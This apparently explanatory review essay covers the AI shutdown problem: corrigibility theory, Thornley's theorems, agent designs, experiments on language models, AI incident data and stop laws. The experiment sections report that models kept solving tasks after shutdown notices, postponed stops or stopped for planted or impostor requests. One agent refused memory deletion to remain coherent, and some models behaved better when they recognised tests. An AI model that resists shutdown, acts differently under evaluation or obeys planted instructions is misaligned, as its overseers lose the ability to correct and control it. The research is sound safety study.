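"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go out to fetch more. Suppose fetching earns a reward of 10 and sorting earns 6. It rains on half of the robot's trips, and staff then turn it back at the door, so it earns nothing. Some learning methods value going to the door by the average reward that followed, which is 5. Because this is less than the 6 for sorting, the robot learns to stay indoors, although the staff wanted only to keep it out of the rain.

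Off-policy methods instead value the walk by the best action available at the door. That value is 10 however often the staff intervene, so the robot continues to go out. This result holds only if people limit how often they interrupt, because a robot that never gets past the door can't learn what fetching is worth.

Safe interruptibility prevents an accidental lesson. It doesn't cover an agent that already understands the switch and plans around it.

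### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues used the word *corrigible* in 2015 for an agent that cooperates with attempts to correct it. Thorstad lists their four conditions. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves.

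One way to meet the first condition is to compensate the agent for being shut down. If it expects a reward of 4 for carrying on, it receives 4 when somebody presses the button, so it has no reason to prevent the press. But it also has no reason to make even a small effort to repair a broken button, which the third condition requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this method makes a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

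An agent may obey a shutdown command by closing itself down but leave a helper program running. *Human Control* (2023) therefore separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which counts as complete only when any subagents have also stopped.

Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. An agent may obey an operator who stops it when stopping does harm, and one that refuses to stop may happen to do good.

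### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley reduced the problem to three requirements in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). An agent should shut down when somebody presses its shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved three theorems about how these requirements conflict.

By the first theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing. One with the opposite preference will try to cause it. According to Thorstad, the proof makes six assumptions:

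1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
4. It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
5. It predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.
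6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what results.

Suppose an agent expects a value of 100 if nobody presses its shutdown button and 40 if somebody does. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that somebody will press it, so the expected value is 70. Tampering with the button cuts that chance to 10% and raises the expected value to 94. Under these assumptions the agent tampers, and would do so even if the act of tampering lowered the expected value by up to 24.

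A designer might try to make the agent indifferent to the button. This is difficult because, by the second theorem, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other. If an agent is indifferent between shutdown and collecting one coin, and also between shutdown and collecting two, then by the second assumption it is indifferent between one coin and two, so it has no reason to collect the second coin.

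The third theorem shows that a more patient agent, meaning one that gives more weight to the future, will give up more now to control the button later. If the gain of 24 lies ten steps ahead, an agent that values each step at 90% of the one before would give up about 8 for it. At 99%, it would give up nearly 22. Patience is useful in long projects, so developers have a reason to want it.

Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to do anything. His dog, for example, drops things it would otherwise have eaten when he asks it to. A request can change an agent's choice in two ways.

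First, the request is evidence, and an urgent one might raise the agent's estimate of the chance of a disaster, valued at −1,000, from almost zero to 10%. Continuing would then have an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10, which is less than the 40 it expects from shutdown. The off-switch game uses this reasoning. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it by tampering with the button, so it violates the sixth assumption.

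Thornley argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want, or to train them not to tamper with buttons. Thorstad answers that an agent that isn't perfectly obedient can still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe. His reply shows that the theorem alone can't establish that catastrophe is likely. But it depends on agents treating human requests as informative and giving them enough weight, and developers would still have to produce such agents.

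### Three designs and their costs

Several researchers have proposed agents with different preferences, so that blocking the switch gains them nothing.

| Design | Would the agent pay to block its switch? | Would it switch itself off? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference between longer and shorter runs | No | Possibly, at random | It may give up large gains from running longer |
| Stop command ranked above all else | No | Only on command | It stops even when stopping does harm |
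| Shutdown as the main goal | No | Whenever it can | It may neglect its work or find a dangerous way to stop |

**Incomplete preferences.** The coin argument assumes that having no preference means being indifferent, but the two can differ. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, and a slightly higher salary in music might not change that. They would still prefer music with the higher salary to music without it. Thornley's proposed agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers two coins to one when both runs last five steps, but has no preference between a five-step run and a two-step run. It therefore has no reason to give up anything to run longer.

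Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds. An agent moves between squares, collects coins and can press a button that changes the length of the game. The training rewarded agents for varying the length at random and for collecting as many coins as possible within each length. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1 bit for randomness, one that picks the longer game 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both randomness and coin collection.

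Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worth having. If the short game offers one coin and the long game two, an ordinary agent plays the long game and collects two, while the random agent averages 1.5. If the long game offers 100 coins, the random agent averages 50.5 and misses almost half the available coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins. The loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, so it should be small in jobs where the operator decides that.

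**Ranking the stop command first**

Benavoli and colleagues start from a simpler design, in which an agent earns a fixed bonus for obeying. The bonus has to depend on the operator's command, or the agent would switch itself off to collect it. It also has to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth 10 and the bonus is 100, the agent obeys with five tasks left but not with eleven. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because infinity plus 1 is no less than infinity plus 10, and the agent could no longer tell a poor job from a good one.

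One proposal is to rank an agent's options the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first compares options by whether they obey a command to stop, and considers the value of the task only if they tie. No number of tasks can then outweigh the command, and the agent still works well when nobody has given one. Designers would need to build in this ranking, because an agent might not learn it from examples. If the examples don't record whether the operator had ordered a stop, the agent learns to prefer stopping or continuing, whichever is more common in them.

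The drawback is that the agent stops even when stopping does harm. Benavoli and colleagues would handle this outside the agent, as an aircraft has a qualified pilot who can take over from the autopilot. They also admit that absolute rules work badly under uncertainty. A robot with the absolute rule "do not kill" might refuse to drive to a café, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

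They consider a stop command clearer and therefore easier to rank first. But a version of the problem may remain, because an agent with this ranking might abandon any amount of work to check a loose cable that had a one-in-a-million chance of blocking a future stop command. This doesn't arise in their model because the agent only chooses whether to obey. They leave how to build such a system to future work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses a similar ranking and treats preserving access to the switch as a separate value from obeying it.

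An agent whose goal is to shut down has no reason to resist shutdown. Jarryd Martin and colleagues showed in 2016 how to create one by making every reward negative except in the shutdown state, where it is zero. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts itself down instead of working. Such an agent also breaks Thornley's rule against causing the button to be pressed. Thorstad drops that rule because he sees no harm in an agent that seeks shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic.

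Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2025) and Conitzer suggest making shutdown hard to reach, so that the agent works in the meantime. The operator can offer shutdown as a reward for completing a task, or give the agent a second goal to pursue if it can't shut down. In Conitzer's version, the agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so an agent with worrying abilities can break out and press the button, while the outer one is as strong as possible. For example, the operator could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down as soon as it visits, so an agent that gained unrestricted internet access would visit the page and shut down.

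Conitzer lists conditions under which this would keep dangerous AI from being built. Suppose an agent can leave the inner sandbox at capability level 5 and becomes dangerous at level 8. If developers test agents at levels 4, 6 and 9 in turn, the level 6 agent breaks out and shuts down. The developers then have to stop before level 9. The method fails if they jump from 4 to 9, if the agent has a dangerous ability that doesn't open the inner sandbox, or if it delays pressing the button.

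The agent might also pursue its goal in harmful ways. It could create other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or manipulate people into shutting it down. It could waste time trying to escape when it should be working, although Conitzer thinks a well-designed agent would soon give up and turn to its task. An agent that took years to find a way out might shut down after people had come to depend on it.

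Conitzer also doubts that developers would respect the warning. After an agent shut itself down, they could study what had happened before going further, or they could just strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent. Competition might push them to do the latter repeatedly.

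## Experiments on whether language models accept shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models by giving them a task and interrupting it with an order to shut down or a warning that shutdown is coming. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, a model with an unfinished task may have reason to avoid shutdown, but the theory does not predict how often a particular model will do so.

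Most of these experiments test a stop that works only if the model cooperates. An operator can close the harness instead, but many people will first type "stop", and an agent that ignores them may finish deleting a folder before they try something stronger.

### A maths quiz with a shutdown notice

In the best-known experiment, described in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command to get each one. Partway through, each model received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

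According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction in the user's message to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With a clearer instruction to let the shutdown go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

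Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from this experiment that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe:

- Carrying on with the quiz harmed nobody, and the models had no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it.
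- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, one model out of thirteen.
- Other researchers eliminated the resistance by making the instructions clearer.

The third reason holds only if someone has told the models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, each of the three most capable models usually resisted shutdown. An operator who has never thought about shutdown won't have given the instruction.

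### Making the instruction unambiguous

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar quiz in 2025 with clearer instructions. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as failing if it did anything other than immediately ask for the next problem. When plainly instructed to allow shutdown, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 84% of 1,000 trials.

The researchers then told the model that shutdown took priority over the maths, and that it should comply by asking for the next problem. The second instruction mattered because Gemini had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. With both instructions, Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials, and o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, complied in all 500 of theirs. Thorstad also reports that the models still complied when told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

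Some of Gemini's earlier failures may have come from uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This possibility appeared in its written reasoning in 89% of the trials where it failed despite the plain instruction.

Zero failures in 500 trials doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. A model that fails 0.6% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 500 trials without a failure. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not claim that their wording would work in other settings.

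### Three explanations and how to separate them

A model might resist because shutdown would leave its task unfinished. It might have received two conflicting instructions and prioritized the wrong one. Or it might have a preference for continuing, meaning it would choose to keep running even when no task depended on it. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change the experiment.

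| Change to the experiment | Task completion | Unclear instructions | Preference for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown order comes after the task is finished | Resistance disappears | Resistance disappears | Resistance remains |
| The instructions rank shutdown above the task | It falls if the model gives the ranking enough weight | It disappears | It remains, unless obedience outweighs the preference |
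| Another program will finish the task | It falls | Little change | It remains |
| The model must abandon the task but will keep running | It remains | It remains | It disappears |
| The model will be deleted, not just switched off | No change | No change | It rises |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the first change, and all three models complied every time. This result and the one for models facing deletion make it unlikely that those models strongly prefer to continue. They may still have a weak preference, because a model that usually follows instructions would comply despite it.

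The other two explanations are harder to separate, since a model that gives too much weight to its task will also tend to misread an ambiguous instruction in favour of the task. The third change in the table would help, because if resistance fell once another program was due to finish the maths, the unfinished task would be the more likely cause.

If models avoid shutdown only to complete their tasks, that still fits the theory, because Russell's coffee robot avoids shutdown for the same reason. The practical disagreement is about how easily operators can correct the behaviour. They may be able to remove it by adding one sentence to the instructions, but they have to foresee the conflict, and a sentence that overrides a goal in the instructions may not override one that the model acquired in training.

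Training could also turn staying on from a means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that confuses reward, which it receives for an outcome, with value, the reward a situation is likely to lead to. This confusion can keep an agent on even if it was built to shut down. Suppose shutdown earns a reward of 10, and standing beside the button has a value of 9 because shutdown is one step away. An agent that counts this 9 as a reward at every step collects 18 by waiting two steps, more than the 10 it would get for pressing the button.

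*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to detect a preference for self-preservation without staging a shutdown, by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an old program with a better one, but recommend against it on the same facts when the model is itself the old program. The model has no unfinished task in this test, so a drive to complete one couldn't explain the difference.

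### Models released in 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models newer than the 2025 models in the quizzes. They cut off recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop and recorded the model's next response. The recordings came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (working through typed commands), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents.

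The experiment used 50 recordings from each source, six wordings of the request to stop and ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The wordings ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its operator.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller version in which the request arrived as plain text with no proof of who sent it. They also hid requests to stop in files and query results that the agent read while working. An agent should ignore these, because anyone who can edit a file could have put them there. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

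| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
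| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The signature check came with instructions that identified the operator and explained how to respond to a request to stop. These instructions may account for part of the improvement, because a model could comply without checking the signature. Either way, operators can apply the result by telling an agent in advance who may stop it and how.

Grok 4.6's low rates don't show that xAI has fixed the problem in Grok 4, because Biyani and colleagues measured only how models responded to a shutdown request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would pass their test. The maths quiz, by contrast, gave models a chance to prevent a shutdown.

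### What the newer results say about the cause

Biyani and colleagues had another AI model sort the failures by stated reason. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the failures described the request as suspicious and 22% put the task first. On SWE-bench, 14% said the work was nearly finished, and just over half gave no reason. The stated reasons may not be the real causes, but they are more consistent with models trying to finish the task or doubting the request than with models preferring to keep running. The sorting model put some reasons in a mixed category, so the figures don't rule out such a preference.

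Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the signature. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request but still postponed stopping because it had completed a repair and not yet submitted it. After a budget warning with an instruction to stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Other failures look like confusion about the controls. In 18.5% of those on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop, mentioned no unfinished work and then chose "postpone".

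Resistance rates in all three sets were lowest after a message that the task had been cancelled. This would be expected if unfinished work caused the resistance, but also if a preference for continuing to run caused it, because the message didn't mention ending the model's run.

In 77% of the failures without the signature check, the model continued the task and neither refused nor asked for a delay. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures.

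### Stopping for the wrong person

A model can also fail by stopping for planted requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly all genuine requests but also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. An attacker could exploit this to halt an agent that somebody depends on. Qwen stopped for none of the planted requests, but it ignored almost half of the genuine ones when it couldn't check them. With only 32 planted requests per model, small differences between models mean little.

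The case Perez recounts, in which a stranger posed as an agent's owner, comes from *Agents of Chaos*. For this study, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, files and places on a chat server, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agent in this case ran on Kimi K2.5, an earlier model than the one in the table.

The stranger first changed his display name in a channel where the agent already had a record of him, but the agent detected that his user ID had not changed. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It deleted its memory and configuration files at his request. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that it also complied with a system shutdown, but in their caption to the exchange they write only that it began preparing one.

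The same agent refused another researcher's demand to delete its whole memory file, on the grounds that it would cease to exist as a coherent agent. If that refusal reflected a preference for continuing to exist, the agent did not act on that preference when the request seemed to come from its owner.

A model can also agree to stop without actually stopping. Under pressure from the researcher, the agent said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it. It had no way to filter messages or halt its own processing. Biyani and colleagues likewise note that a model's decision to terminate doesn't show that the process has ended for good.

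### From tests to ordinary use

Experiments that force a model to choose between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown may overstate how often models resist shutdown in ordinary work. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed 21 agents in simulated workplaces where nobody asked for anything harmful and a safe solution was always available. The agents took a risky action 15.8% of the time when they had a motive to resist shutdown, compared with 20.9% across all motives and 26.0% when they could save effort.

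These figures aren't comparable with the 88% to 95% in the maths quiz, because Chen and colleagues counted several kinds of risky action, such as deception and disclosing private data, and did not measure how often an agent refused to stop. Their result suggests that the prospect of shutdown leads to harmful behaviour less often than the prospect of a shortcut. They think this may be because developers have focused on shutdown in safety training.

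Asking a model what it thinks of an action is a poor way to find out whether it would take that action. When Chen and colleagues described risky actions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and asked whether they were ethical, it approved 3.25% of them. When it acted as an agent in full scenarios, it took the risky action 20% of the time.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of simulated workplaces, the model misbehaved less when it wrote that it was being tested than when it wrote that the situation was real. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on those tests, but cautions that a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

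Biyani and colleagues used real developers' sessions partly for this reason. They asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was 95% for SWE-bench and 97.5% for Terminal-Bench, but 79% for SWE-chat, close to the 81% for transcripts of real use. If the tested models complied mainly because they recognised the tests, SWE-chat should have produced the most failures. Its failure rate of 1.4% was between the other two, but SWE-chat also used different software and scoring rules, which could hide such an effect.

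## Who answers when a harmful system is not stopped

Perez found that in recorded incidents of AI harm, systems very rarely resisted being stopped, and far more often nothing stopped them. Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit.

He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents from 2003 to 2026 using the same summaries and published reports. Excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

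In 972 of these, or about 80%, the system kept running or the harm ran its course. An apology, a lawsuit or a later software update did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in California ran into a small child, who suffered a scrape and minor bruising, and then resumed its patrol.

The system was stopped in the other 241 incidents. In 76 of them, a company or other private organisation withdrew it, as Microsoft did in 2016 when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day for posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, stopped only 32. Thirteen of the court orders came from private claims such as contract or tort, so private lawsuits stopped the system in about 1% of all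 the incidents.

### What was missing

Perez also looked for what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 incidents, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, nobody had a way to stop the system, either because the technology had not been built or because nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make others use it.

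| Type of harm or system | Incidents with an absent stop | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 632 | 80% | 20% |
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational harm | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| Non-agentic tools | 538 | 87% | 13% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 59 | 58% | 42% |
| Agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision | 35 | 14% | 86% |

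For years, American courts used scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, despite evidence of inaccuracy and racial bias. Switching it off would have been technically easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing it and the authority to suspend it.

Of the 30 cases involving agentic systems where technology was missing, 23 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents. But chatbots accounted for 18 of the 51 cases of physical harm where technology was missing, mostly through self-harm or medical advice.

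Stops were more common for agentic systems (32%) than for systems that assist a human decision (23%) or non-agentic tools (18%). According to Perez, the data can't show whether people are warier of autonomous machines or whether those machines are more dangerous.

Only two incidents involved a system that resisted a stop, and neither is a clear case of a system trying to avoid being switched off. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to pull over. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

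### How reliable the figures are

The 80% figure covers publicly reported incidents. If an engineer notices a fault and quietly stops the system, the public will probably never hear about it. Suppose 1,000 systems begin to cause harm and staff stop 600 of them early. If 5% of the stopped cases and 50% of the others become public, a database will contain 30 stopped systems and 200 unstopped ones, so 87% will appear not to have been stopped, although the true figure is 40%. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, which reduces this bias, but nobody knows by how much.

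The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, especially since most incidents have the same answer, "no stop". A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46 for what stopped the system. This implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, and that they agreed 17 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 37. Kappa was 0.32 for feasibility. A common rule of thumb rates 0.46 as moderate agreement and 0.32 as fair, though kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates.

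Where the two models disagreed, Perez relied on his own judgement, fixed rules and, for the remaining cases, a convention that worked against his argument. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, 83% involved no stop, so this result doesn't depend on how he settled the rest. The models could still make the same mistake. When he re-examined 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five of the classifications.

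The finding that authority was missing more often than technology is much less secure. Perez decided in advance to count harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as fabricated images, as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. This rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. He acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this choice.

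A stop is also hard to distinguish from a late reaction. The mall's removal of its robots from service within days of the collision did not count as a stop, but Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian did.

The two models often gave different answers about whether a stop was available when operators could have switched off their own system but had no legal duty to do so. Whether a stop was available also affects blame, because people judge someone who ignored a switch differently from someone who never had one.

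### When nobody could stop the system

If nobody could stop a system when it caused harm, responsibility depends on earlier decisions. Perez describes a scenario in which an AI agent controls an internet-connected oven and lets it overheat while only a child is at home. The child may see smoke but has no account and doesn't understand the system.

The model's developer may not know that its model is connected to an oven. The cloud company can shut down the server but has no sign of a fire. The oven's maker, the deployer here because it put the model to use, knew that ovens overheat and could have fitted a mechanical switch or a heat-triggered cut-off, so it bears the most responsibility. The developer would share the blame if it had advertised the model as safe for unsupervised control of appliances.

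Responsibility is harder to assign when many parties hold copies. Suppose someone uses a downloaded model to make a fake intimate image of a woman and posts it on several sites. The person who made it is plainly to blame but can't retrieve the copies. The woman may be the first to recognise the harm, but she controls none of the sites. Each site can delete its own copy but may not know that the image is fake. The developer can't switch off a model on somebody else's computer, though it could have considered this use before releasing the weights.

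A legal duty can create a way to stop harm where none existed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the United States passed in May 2025, requires a platform to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. A platform that ignores the request can no longer argue that it didn't know about the harm or that stopping it was somebody else's job.

### When somebody could have stopped it but did not

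On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road. The safety driver at the wheel could have braked, but she was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but had not correctly predicted her path. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's own computer was driving.

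No outside network or cloud operator could have noticed the danger and acted in 5.6 seconds. The driver could have, and her inattention was a serious failure. But Uber, which both developed and deployed the system, had more time and information. It had reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

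Even trained, attentive people may not use a stop. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high on final approach. They do so in only about 3% of such cases, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. An airline that knows this can't reasonably treat the next case as one pilot's lapse. It has to find out why its pilots continue, and perhaps install warnings that are harder to ignore.

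With an AI service, the organisation that first sees the harm often can't stop the whole system. Suppose a hospital discovers on Monday that an AI assistant is recommending double doses for children. It stops using the assistant and tells the developer on Tuesday, but 40 other hospitals continue to use it. The developer could have stopped the assistant before the report but may not have known about the fault, so it is much more clearly responsible for any harm on Wednesday than for earlier harm. If the hospital had kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, it would share the blame for harm at the other hospitals.

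The cloud company hosting the assistant could also cut it off, but the company can't judge whether a dose is correct. It would become responsible only if it ignored a credible warning or an official order. A nurse can't be expected to stop the service everywhere, although she may be able to refuse a dose she recognises as dangerous.

### When somebody stops the wrong thing

Shutting down a machine can be a reasonable decision and still have terrible results. On the night of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. As Perez recounts, he set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure and the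 train rolled into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

The firefighters had the authority and a good reason to stop the engine, but apparently didn't know it was helping to hold the train. The engineer knew how many brakes he had set. The railway was responsible for instructions that protected the locomotive but didn't ensure that the train would stay in place. In 2018 a jury acquitted the engineer and two colleagues of criminal negligence.

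It is fairer to judge a stop by what people could have known at the time, but outsiders can do this only if those who ordered it give their reasons. The US government gave no specific finding to support its June 2026 order to Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was a reasonable precaution or a mistake. Anthropic disputed the danger but had to obey. Its business customers could only turn to other models. A cloud host would have had no better basis for judging the danger.

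A stop may also cost people money even if a court rejects it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal judge blocked the suspension, and the government issued another. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The judge had held the government in contempt and awarded one company more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed that ruling.

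If a company dismisses employees for stopping a system needlessly but excuses them for stopping it too late, they will wait until they are certain a stop is needed. If it punishes only late stops, they will stop the system whenever they have a doubt.

### The person at the button

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped the wrong equipment because their instruments were misleading. Early on March 28, 1979, a loss of cooling water triggered an automatic shutdown of the reactor, and backup pumps started. A valve then stuck open and let more water escape. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on the level in a tank, which remained full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

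*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how news coverage focused on the operators' errors, although the control room's design had contributed to them and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish calls the operators' position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a person with little control protects the technological system by absorbing the blame. Elish objects that blaming the operators leaves out the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what they could see and do, though she doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes.

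A *liability sponge* is a person who absorbs legal responsibility in the same way. The term comes from Elish and Hwang's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), a history of autopilots and cruise control, which found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work. In more recent experiments, people eligible for jury service placed most of the fault on a human who had taken over from a machine, even when the handover left that person almost no chance of succeeding.

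Part of the difficulty is *automation bias*, people's tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. They can also override a machine that is right, and their attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them. An MIT Technology Review article on Elish's work cites research showing that people have always been poor at taking over calmly at the last minute. In a 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that the policies justify the algorithms by relying on human checks that people can't perform.

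Some laws, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, rely on an overseer with a stop button. Suppose a bank employee oversees an AI agent that approves 1,200 transfers in an eight-hour shift. She can stop the agent at any moment, and her contract makes her responsible for its errors. A proper check takes four minutes, so she can check only 120 transfers, or one in ten. Her screen shows the agent's summary of each invoice but not the invoice itself.

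Blame normally requires that a person could have known about a danger and acted on it. If the agent pays a forged invoice, the only person watching could have stopped it with the button, but the button didn't help her recognize the forgery. She had only 24 seconds per transfer, and stopping the agent whenever she was unsure would have halted the bank's payments. The prospect of blame might keep her alert, but it can't give her more time to check each transfer.

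If an alarm alerted her that the agent had sent 50 payments to one new account in ten minutes, she would have both the information and the time to act, and failing to press the button would largely be her fault. Without such an alarm, the main responsibility lies with the bank, which chose the workload, the screen and the number of staff. The agent's developer would share that responsibility if it knew how often the agent accepted forgeries but didn't tell the bank. The employee should still tell her manager that she can check only one transfer in ten. If the manager leaves the workload unchanged, the bank has knowingly accepted the risk from the unchecked transfers.

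## Laws that require or allow AI systems to be stopped

A law can require developers to build a way to stop an AI system, require operators to stop the system in certain circumstances, or give a public authority the power to order a stop. Each of these measures is weak without the others. If a hospital's AI assistant recommends twice the correct dose, a regulator's order to stop it achieves little unless the developer can switch it off, and a working switch doesn't help if nobody is required to use it.

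### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 has three kinds of rules on stopping AI systems, which apply to different systems and different people. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that a human overseer can intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help to run critical infrastructure.

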